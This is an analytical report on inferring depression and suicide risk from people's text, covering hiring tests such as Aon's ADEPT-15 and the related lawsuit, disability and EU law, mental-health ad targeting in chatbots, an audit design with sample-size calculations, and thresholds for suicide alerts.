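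The documentation also gives reason to doubt that the test measures stable traits. Aon gave it to the same people twice, two weeks apart. For 10 of the 15 traits, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.7, the minimum that Aon recommended to employers on its own blog. The lowest was 0.44. Some of this instability may be chance, and some may reflect changes in mood, but neither is much use to an employer that wants to know how someone will behave for years.

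vidAssess-AI applies the same 15 traits to recorded video interviews. Research by one of its developers describes how it turns speech into text with an IBM service and then uses a version of BERT to label parts of the answer as positive or negative signs of each trait. Aon said that it does not score visual cues because that technology is not advanced enough. The ACLU warns that transcription errors could make the scores less fair, and cites a 2020 study in which an IBM system made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. It acknowledges that Aon may use a different version.

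Nobody has shown publicly that vidAssess-AI gives depressed applicants lower scores. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) also covers vidAssess-AI, another Aon tool. It lists the employers that use vidAssess-AI as unknown and reports no public tests of the tool's validity or its effect on different groups, so vidAssess-AI counts as a product for sale.

Aon rejects the allegations. It told Legal Dive that its assessments are meant to be fair to everyone and follow industry best practice and legal, professional and federal employment guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screenings and reviews. Those other steps matter less if the assessment comes first, and Aon advertised its assessments as a way to screen out applicants before anyone read their résumés. Its marketing described one company that had screened out 62% of applicants this way.

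### The lawsuit against Aon and MarketStar

On December 3, 2025, Dustin Jones sued Aon and MarketStar, a company that runs sales teams for other businesses, in a federal court in Illinois. Jones has diagnoses of autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and chronic depression, among others. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar required applicants to take ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, a memory test. It also alleges that the tests discriminate by race and disability and amount to medical examinations. Jones wants to represent other applicants with mental health or cognitive conditions, as well as African American applicants.

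Jones applied for a sales engineering job in February 2023 and took both tests six days later. He alleges that MarketStar often rejects low scorers before anyone reads their applications. But he reports several interviews that went well, so the tests evidently did not stop him at that stage. He claims only "upon information and belief" that the tests contributed to his rejection.

The evidence is more direct on race than on depression. The lawsuit cites Aon's own data, in which Black test-takers scored about half a standard deviation lower than white test-takers on gridChallenge. For mental illness, it relies on the overlap between traits and symptoms, as the ACLU does, and alleges that Aon never studied how applicants with depression or anxiety perform.

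The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, had closed Jones's earlier complaint and given him permission to sue. That permission is a procedural step and doesn't mean the agency agreed with him. No ruling on his claims had been reported by early December 2026.

### When a test becomes a medical examination

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may not ask applicants about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer, though it may ask whether they can do the job. After a conditional offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering that kind of job has to take one.

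EEOC guidance lists factors for deciding whether a test is medical, including whether a health professional gives or interprets it, whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment, and whether people normally take it in a medical setting. One factor can be enough. A test that produces evidence of depression is usually medical, while a test of honesty or work habits usually isn't.

A federal appeals court applied this distinction to a personality test in 2005. The retailer Rent-A-Center had given employees seeking promotion a test that included questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. No psychologist interpreted the answers, and the company said it was interested only in personality. The court still ruled that the test was a medical examination, because the inventory's designers had intended it, at least in part, to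 reveal mental illness. The ruling binds the Illinois court that is hearing Jones's case.

ADEPT-15 is harder to classify because Aon designed it for employers, but the ACLU points out that Aon drew some of the test's statements from the NEO-PI, a personality test that both employers and clinicians use. A system that estimated applicants' PHQ-8 scores from interview transcripts would probably be much easier to classify, because the PHQ-8 measures depression even if the system labels the result "resilience".

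A newer complaint relies on the medical-examination argument. On October 6, 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a hiring test by Criteria Corporation in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU argues that Emotify probably counts as a medical or psychological examination because it closely resembles clinical tests for autism. Emotify doesn't analyze text or look for depression, but the same argument could apply to a text-based test that closely follows a depression questionnaire.

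The ADA's other restriction covers tests, medical or not, that screen out people with disabilities. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it measures something the job requires and that the applicant could not do the job even with reasonable adjustments. An employer might be able to show that an emergency dispatcher needs a calm manner, but would find it harder to show that a machine operator needs to be optimistic. The ACLU notes that Aon included ADEPT-15 in a set of tests for drivers and machine operators.

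Other laws may apply, depending on what a score is said to measure. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) describes a Massachusetts applicant who sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews scored for "reliability, honesty, and integrity". He alleged that the interviews broke a state ban on lie detector tests in hiring. A judge allowed the case to proceed and the parties then settled, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

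### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban doesn't appear to cover inference from text alone, because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that analyze only the content of written text. The guidelines do apply the ban to systems used on job applicants, and they treat typing rhythm as biometric data.

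An employer could therefore break the ban by inferring distress from an applicant's voice, but probably not by inferring it from a transcript of the same words. Calling the voice system a wellness tool would not exempt it, because the guidelines say the medical exception does not cover detecting burnout or depression at work. Inferring distress from the transcript could still break other laws, including data protection law.

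Text-based systems may instead fall into the Act's high-risk category, which includes AI that evaluates job applicants and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, human oversight and monitoring. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, a vendor that calls its product "AI Act compliant" may not have met them.

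Gen Re distinguishes AI that materially influences underwriting decisions, which the Act treats as high-risk, from AI that only summarizes information for an underwriter. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Gen Re warns that errors in checking for missing evidence can influence later decisions, and a summary that wrongly lists depression could do the same. A reviewer should judge the system by how often underwriters go back to the original records.

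### Questions for a vendor

Buyers should get the answers in writing and keep copies of any technical documents. The ACLU says that Aon disabled the public link to its ADEPT-15 documentation after the organization filed its charges with the EEOC.

| Question | Answer that should count against the vendor |
|---|---|
| Which organizations use this system, and for what decisions? | A demonstration, a patent or a list of clients who may have bought something else |
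| What exactly does it read? | "All available data", or text that people wrote for another purpose, such as private messages and old posts |
| What does each score measure, and where did the scale come from? | Traits such as "positivity" or "resilience", with no evidence that they differ from the absence of depression |
| How do people with depression or anxiety score compared with other people? | "The test is bias-free", or results for race and sex only |
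| Does the score predict performance in this particular job, or claims on this kind of policy? | "It works for every role", or accuracy at predicting another test |
| Would the same person get a similar score two weeks later? | A correlation below 0.7, or no figure |
| Can we submit the same answers twice, with a mention of therapy added to one copy? | A refusal, or a large change in the score |
| Does every condition in a medical summary link to the sentence that supports it? | No links, or conditions that no clinician recorded |
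| Can the person see the score, challenge it or ask for another kind of assessment? | "The score belongs to our client", or adjustments for physical disabilities only |
| Which uses does the contract forbid, and how do you check? | A promise that the vendor won't put in the contract |

A vendor has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because applicants could rehearse the answers, but this doesn't justify withholding average scores for people with and without depression. If the vendor has never collected those averages, the buyer should ask for a trial with volunteers who complete the PHQ-8 separately, and should not use the test to reject anyone before seeing the results.

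## Checking uses in advertising

The use of inferred depression is harder to prove or rule out in advertising than in insurance or hiring. An insurer or employer must attach a score to a particular applicant before acting on it, but an advertising system can show depressed people different ads without storing anything about depression. No large advertising platform has publicly confirmed that it estimates unstated depression from users' writing to choose ads. On the scale used for insurance and hiring, that use is therefore a technical possibility, though some closely related uses are documented.

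### How an ad can follow a mood without naming it

Suppose the writer of the Sunday message asks a chatbot how to stop waking at three in the morning. The system could show an ad for a sleep supplement because it matches the topic of the conversation. The system would then be responding to a symptom of depression, but it would show the same ad to a parent woken by a colicky baby.

The system could also look for people who resemble earlier buyers. The supplement company uploads its customer list, and the platform fits a model to find similar users. Suppose that 3% of depressed people and 1% of everyone else buy the supplement. If 800 of 10,000 adults are depressed, the buyers will be 24 depressed people and 92 others. Depressed people are then 8% of the population but 21% of the buyers, so an audience built to resemble the buyers will probably include a disproportionate number of depressed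 people, even though nobody asked the platform to target them.

Or the system could estimate that the writer is depressed and store the estimate as an explicit label, which advertisers can then select.

| Route | What the system stores | What an auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the conversation | The text, the ad and perhaps a subject such as "sleep" | Run test conversations and compare the ads |
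| Similarity to earlier buyers | A customer list and a set of numerical weights | Find out independently which users are depressed, then compare their ads with other people's |
| Explicit label | A named field or audience | Search the database, or the menu that advertisers choose from |

Of the three routes, only the label is easy to audit, because an auditor with access can search for it. The other two leave logs, but the word "depression" may not appear in them. Even a label can be hard to recognize if it has a vague name such as "needs a lift".

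### Facebook's document about teenagers

In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff in Australia had prepared for an advertiser. The document described how the company could work out from posts, photos and other activity when users as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook replied that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the work to target ads.

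The reply rules out an explicit label that advertisers could select, but it doesn't address whether Facebook's systems, which learn who responds to which ad, had come to show some products more often to unhappy teenagers.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, gave a different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and had let advertisers act on it. In her example, a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an ad for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Her senior job there at the time gives her account some weight, but the public record contains no ad delivery logs that would settle the matter. Her example also wouldn't require labeling the girl's mental state,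 since a rule or model that reacts to deleted selfies would be enough.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In the clearest documented cases, companies shared health information that users had given them, rather than inferring it from text. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against BetterHelp, an online counseling service. According to the FTC, BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health information private, then shared email addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. It also told Facebook which people had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The FTC said this brought in tens of thousands of paying users. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the order bars it from sharing health data for advertising.

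In 2024, the FTC took similar action against Cerebral, a telehealth company that treats depression and anxiety. The agency alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok.

Neither company needed a language model, because their users had already said why they wanted help. But the list that BetterHelp supplied would have let Facebook's software identify what people who seek therapy have in common, then look for the same traits in people who had told nobody they wanted help. These cases came to light partly because both companies had sent data to outsiders, which a chatbot company that picks ads itself has less reason to do.

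### What selects an ad in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. In late 2026 they can appear for adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, usually below an answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists what the system considers:

- the current conversation, including what the user seems to want from it
- the ad's own text and the web page it links to
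- the advertiser's "context hints", which describe the conversations where the ad would be relevant
- general location and language
- past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads, if the user has personalization turned on

Eligible ads then compete in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, so a more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid. The matching uses more than keywords. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of the conversation.

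Accounts of ad personalization differ. According to the help page, past chats can influence ads when personalization is on. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote in August that users would first be offered the choice to opt in, and that memories were not used to choose ads until then. The difference may be regional, since OpenAI says personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. An auditor should record the settings on each test account instead of relying on either description.

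OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats, memories, names or sensitive information, only totals such as views and clicks. But a company that runs an ad only in conversations about sleeplessness can guess why each visitor to the linked page came. Other services share data more directly. *Tracking Conversations* (Ethan Wang, 2026) found 15 chatbots that shared conversation addresses or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media companies.

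### OpenAI's rules on mental health

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, exclude ads from conversations about "significant mental health distress involving a specific person". They also exclude ads from conversations about grief, loneliness, emotional dependence on ChatGPT, any suicide or self-harm crisis, and sensitive health conditions of the user, a relative or a close friend. Ads may still appear if a conversation only mentions one of these topics in passing, but calling the content fiction doesn't automatically make ads acceptable.

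Separate rules govern who can advertise. OpenAI may approve some US health advertisers case by case. Its examples include health insurers, hospitals, medical testing companies and sellers of supplements and health apps, but not therapy services. It bans health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions", and it generally prohibits medical advertising outside the US.

The rules became both looser and more specific during the year:

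| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI promises no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, mental health and politics |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice is no longer blocked by default, though sensitive conversations still are |
| By June | The excluded contexts include "mental and personal health conversations" |
| July | OpenAI clarifies which health advertisers can qualify, and in which countries |
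| November | OpenAI adds detail on where ads may appear |

The February promise comes from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Before the launch, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticized OpenAI for not defining "sensitive". The June entry comes from Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, which compared archived copies of the policy and found that an earlier one did not list personal health conversations.

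Together, these changes made the rule depend on the user's mental state rather than the topic. A general question about how antidepressants work might now carry an ad, while "my antidepressants have stopped working" should not. The distinction is sensible, but to keep ads away from depressed users, a system must infer whether a particular person is distressed.

Wrongly flagging someone as distressed does less harm here than missing someone who is. A person flagged by mistake sees one fewer ad, so OpenAI could set the filter's cut-off low without harming users. If the filter misses someone, an advertiser may reach that person at a bad moment. The people it misses are likely to be those who don't say how they feel, because OpenAI's safeguards take into account whether someone has disclosed a sensitive situation. The Sunday writer, who asked for help wording an apology for a missed lunch, might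 well see an ad.

OpenAI doesn't say in its policies or help page whether a past conversation about depression can influence an ad in a later conversation about bedding, since the exclusions concern where an ad appears. It also doesn't say whether it keeps the filter's decisions. A log of conversations withheld from advertising because of mental distress would explicitly label those conversations as showing distress.

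### What outside tests found

In October 2026, the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to learn how its ad targeting worked. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reports that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to its users. Advertisers can target the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, but they can use smaller lists to exclude people from seeing an ad.

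Advertisers could use this to get around the rule on conversations. A company with a list of people it believes to be depressed could show them ads while they plan a holiday, or hide an offer from them, without telling OpenAI what they have in common. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours, which protects the people on the list but removes evidence an auditor would want. The 404 Media ads were about privacy, so the test shows that the tool exists, but not that anyone has used it this way.

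*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the underlying study, which the three published in August with Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts with different incomes and racial backgrounds, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower for each extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 64% lower over a gap of $50,000. The study can't explain this pattern, and it found no significant difference by race. The accounts did not differ in distress, so the study did not test whether distress affects who sees ads.

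Counts of ads near health topics are easy to misread. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the marketing company SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, compared with 25.94% of all its prompts. The prompts were commercial queries, not personal health conversations, so the figures don't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

Without such rules, a chatbot can show ads to users who say they are children and mention depression. For The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026), a reporter sent DeepAI's chatbot 52 prompts, each time claiming to be 12 years old and mentioning something sensitive. The chatbot showed ads after 45 of them. A prompt about struggling with depression and wanting medication produced an ad for a $39.99 meditation course that promised to help end "clinical-grade depression".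 DeepAI's founder said that software writes such ads almost instantly by combining the prompt with the product, and that the brand never sees the message. The prompt mentioned depression explicitly, so the system did not need to infer it or store a label.

### What other companies promise

Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads on its social networks since December 2025. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that Meta excludes users in the UK, the EU and South Korea, and that Meta says it won't use conversations about sensitive topics, including health. The paper adds that it is unclear how Meta will separate out those topics. For example, if someone tells the assistant "I can't face people this week", Meta might not recognize the conversation as being about health.

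Google shows ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine. Its personalized advertising policy has long barred advertisers from targeting people by health condition, including mental health. That policy doesn't limit what Google's own software can infer from a search such as "why do I wake up at 3am". Google said in a 2025 privacy notice that it was not using chats in its separate Gemini app to show ads and would tell users if that changed.

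Microsoft also shows ads in its assistant, Copilot. According to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), the company planned a feature that would draw on the whole session instead of just the latest prompt, which would give the system more chance to pick up a user's mood. Anthropic has said its chatbot, Claude, will not carry ads.

### Whether the law treats an inference as health data

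Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data on mental health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that the article also covers data from which sensitive information can be deduced. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online, which would have let readers deduce the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, ordinary messages can count as health data when a company uses them to deduce that the writer is depressed.

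In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. The court has not said how high the probability must be. If a 16% chance of depression were enough, almost any personal message might count as health data.

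A European Commission draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have excluded most inferences. The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published later that month, but it did propose a narrower definition of personal data and a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems. A reviewer should check whether any part of this proposal has taken effect. It is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that became law in July 2026.

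*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for ad targeting, and that auditors struggle to verify compliance when a system infers the sensitive trait from other data. YouTube's auditors checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories. That check would detect an explicit label among the options offered to advertisers but miss both of the other routes.

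Among US laws, Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closest to directly addressing inferences about mental health. It covers information about a person's past, present or future mental health, including what a company infers from non-health data with an algorithm. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what the requested service requires, and a signed authorization to sell them. People can sue over violations. The law clearly covers a stored estimate of a person's depression, but it is less certain whether it covers a system that shows a supplement ad to someone who writes "awake since three" without linking the writer to any condition.

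California counts inferences about someone, including their psychological trends, as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of that person. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask for their data are generally entitled to see these inferences, even those drawn from public information. People can also limit how a business uses their sensitive data, but only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about them. In 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that the reader had a serious diagnosis.

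HIPAA usually doesn't apply, because it covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them, but not social networks or general chatbots. It protects a sentence about waking at three in a message to a clinic, but not the same sentence typed into ChatGPT. State laws cover some of what HIPAA doesn't. Utah, for instance, bars mental health chatbots from using what a person types to choose ads for other products, according to The Capitol Forum.

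### An audit with matched accounts

Outsiders can test whether signs of distress change the ads a user sees, even though they can't inspect a company's stored labels or model weights. Researchers already run similar audits with simulated users. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) compared TikTok accounts on cheap and expensive phones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gave language models written personas that specified age, sex, race, education, location and politics. To adapt this method to distress, an auditor would give each pair of simulated users the same persona and vary only the conversation history.

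1. Create pairs of adult accounts with the same age, sex, location, device and settings, and turn personalization on.
2. Give one account a week of chats with implied signs of distress, such as early waking, avoiding friends and feeling useless. Don't state a diagnosis.
3. Give the other account chats of the same length on the same subjects, with ordinary explanations. It also wakes at three and misses lunch, but because of a new puppy. Without this step, the audit would detect interest in sleep, not distress.
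4. Open new chats on both accounts at the same moment and ask identical everyday questions about bedding, travel or food. Timing matters because OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between April and November 2026.
5. Record every ad, and have people who don't know which account it came from sort the ads into categories.

The main outcome should be the share of answers in step 4 that include an ad from categories chosen in advance, such as sleep aids, supplements, self-help courses and loans. The share with any ad is a useful second outcome. A difference in these new chats would suggest that the system carries something over from the earlier ones. The auditor should analyze the distressed chats separately, because fewer ads are expected there under OpenAI's rules.

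Errors in sorting ads into categories can make a real effect look smaller. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of ads on TikTok, automatic labels for the type of ad matched human annotators about 90% of the time. If category labels were also right 90% of the time, and the chosen categories actually made up 7.7% of one group's ads and 15.4% of the other's, the audit would record about 16% and 22%, so a doubling would look like an increase of less than 40%.

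The number of accounts depends on how common ads are. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reports a marketing company's count of ads on about 13% of answers. For two groups with ad rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers each group needs is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. But answers from one account resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of answers from separate accounts. If each account answers m questions and the correlation between its answers is r, the auditor must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. The last column assumes 50 questions per account and a correlation of 0.05, which a small pilot should check.

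| Difference to detect | Independent answers per group | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any ad: 13% against 6.5% | 323 | 23 |
| Any ad: 13% against 10% | 1,771 | 123 |
| Any ad: 13% against 12% | 17,166 | 1,185 |
| Ad from the chosen categories: 1% against 2% | 2,316 | 160 |

Asking each account more questions helps only up to a point, because if answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.05, they can never provide more information than 20 independent answers. An audit with 91 accounts split into two groups could detect a halving of the ad rate but would probably miss a fall from 13% to 10%. If ads were as rare as in Friedler and colleagues' study, at about three per 100 conversations, detecting the same proportional fall would take about five times as many answers. Close matching within pairs could somewhat reduce the sample sizes needed.

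If the audit finds a difference, the auditor should repeat the audit with personalization turned off. If the difference disappears, it came from past chats or memory. If it remains, it probably means that the accounts were not well matched or that the system uses signals its settings don't control.

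## Detecting suicide risk in chatbot conversations

Many people want a chatbot to respond when a user is suicidal. New York and California require this of companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Checking conversations for suicide risk is a recent practice. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article carried by Khaleej Times, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. By late 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described classifiers that assessed text, images and audio in real time.

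Some of this work involves no inference. A user who writes "I've decided to end my life" has disclosed it, and the system only has to recognize the sentence. Other messages are harder, such as this invented one:

> Can you turn this into a checklist for my sister? Cat has his pill at breakfast, vet's number is on the fridge, Dev has the spare key. She's taking him from Friday.

The person who wrote the checklist may be going on holiday or into hospital. But the checklist is alarming if they wrote two days earlier that everyone would be relieved once they were gone.

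### From a score to a phone call

A company can respond in several steps, and few services take all of them.

| Step | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A classifier estimates how likely it is that the conversation shows suicidal thoughts or plans | Nobody, though the company may log the score |
| Threshold | Software flags every conversation that scores above a set level | Nobody, with the same exception |
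| Reply | The chatbot withholds dangerous details, gives a crisis line or suggests telling someone | The user, who may guess that the system has flagged them |
| Note | A model writes a summary for use in later conversations | Nobody new, but the inference now outlasts the conversation |
| Review | An employee or contractor reads the conversation and judges how urgent the danger is | The reviewer |
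| Alert | The company contacts a parent, or an emergency contact the user has chosen | That person, who may learn the topic but not the words |
| Emergency call | The company gives the police or an ambulance service a name and a location | The responders, and probably anyone at home |

The process begins with an inference about a piece of text and ends with a company telling strangers that a named person may be about to die.

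ChatGPT refers suicidal users to the 988 crisis line in the United States and to Samaritans in the UK, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that in the most serious cases ChatGPT tells people to seek emergency help. These responses stay within the conversation, but when OpenAI detects a user planning to harm somebody else, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

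OpenAI treats teenagers with a linked parent account differently from other users. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that a small trained team would review signs of acute distress and then contact the parents.

The notes are newer, and OpenAI calls them safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). A specially trained model writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With such a note, ChatGPT could connect the cat's pills with the remark from two days before.

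### What OpenAI has published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports. NPR applied that to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI has since passed a billion weekly users, so the same rate would now mean at least 1.5 million.

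That number does not measure how many people will attempt suicide. It also leaves out people who give only indirect signs, like the writer of the checklist. False alarms could inflate it. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users and the company did not correct for this, two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15% would be false alarms.

The performance figures in the May post describe ChatGPT's replies, not a detector's errors. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first system would still fail four times as often as the second. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't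 show how often ChatGPT responds safely in general.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention because a factual error could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

To choose a threshold, a reviewer would need the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the post contains neither.

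### Setting the threshold for a million conversations

Suppose that 1,000 of one million conversations (0.1%) come from people at risk of suicide. This rate may be too high, because OpenAI's 0.15% counts users over a week, and most users probably have several conversations in that time. Suppose also that the classifier has an AUC of 0.98, and that the scores of at-risk and other conversations follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.98 is far better than the results for inferring depression from ordinary posts, but many suicidal users say outright that they are suicidal, which makes them easier to detect. Because the AUC is assumed, the table shows only how the trade-off works.

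| Share of other conversations flagged | At-risk conversations found | Missed | False alerts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 912 | 88 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 750 | 250 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 464 | 536 | 999 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 236 | 764 | 100 | 70% |

As with the depression model, a stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more people. Moving from the strictest threshold in the table to the next one finds another 228 at-risk conversations and adds 899 false alerts, or about four for each extra conversation found. The next move adds about 31 false alerts per extra conversation, and the last adds about 247.

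Whether that is worth paying depends on what a flag sets off. If it adds two sentences and a phone number to a reply, then 247 people who didn't need the number each lose a few seconds so that one person who did need it sees it. That may well be a good trade, although users will ignore a message that they see too often. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries, which suggests that extra caution can be cheap. (How a refusal feels to someone in distress is a separate matter.)

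A police visit is different because it can frighten or humiliate people and may end in an involuntary hospital stay. In the worst cases, officers have hurt the person they came to help. Even at the strictest threshold, officers would visit 100 homes where nobody was at risk for every 236 where somebody was. At the next threshold, they would visit nearly 900 more homes where nobody was at risk.

A company therefore needs at least two thresholds, a low one for changing the chatbot's reply and a much higher one for telling anyone else. It can also have a person review conversations that fall between the two.

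### The reviewers' workload

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One former reviewer, whom it calls Sarah, felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living.

Reviewers are likely to fall behind. Suppose a billion users each have one conversation a week and each review takes five minutes. With the error rates in the table, a threshold that flags 0.1% of safe conversations would produce about 1.5 million flags a week, enough to keep 3,000 people busy full time. Even the strictest threshold would require about 700 people. A small team would have to raise the threshold further, review only a sample of the flagged conversations, or read many of them late.

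Delay matters more here than in most content moderation. Removing a fraudulent account a few days late is still useful, but a suicidal crisis may last only hours. If reviewers are days behind, most people in practice get only the automatic reply.

People other than these reviewers also read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Their job is to improve the model, including by making it less sycophantic, and not to look for users in danger. A contractor could therefore read a conversation with a user in crisis without anyone being assigned to help that user.

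### The October 2026 tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested it with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch, and rated it an "unacceptable risk". The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families.

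Its most striking result is that no parent account received an alert when testers posed as teenagers in crisis, although OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures.

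Alerts did arrive in the institute's longer-running tests:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists said warranted crisis resources | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days | Within an hour |

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any single conversation is. If so, they would poorly protect a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then discloses a crisis.

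OpenAI gave the institute another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before linking had finished. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it didn't publish how many. If there were six, a system that alerted parents in 39% of such cases would still have had a 5% chance of sending no alerts. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free. So the test shows that a parent can't count on an alert in the first hours, but it doesn't establish that history is the reason.

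The institute also examined the replies. Of 390 mental health prompts, its psychiatrists had marked 201 in advance as needing a crisis resource. These are the results for accounts registered to a 13-year-old:

| Reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Any hotline, named professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
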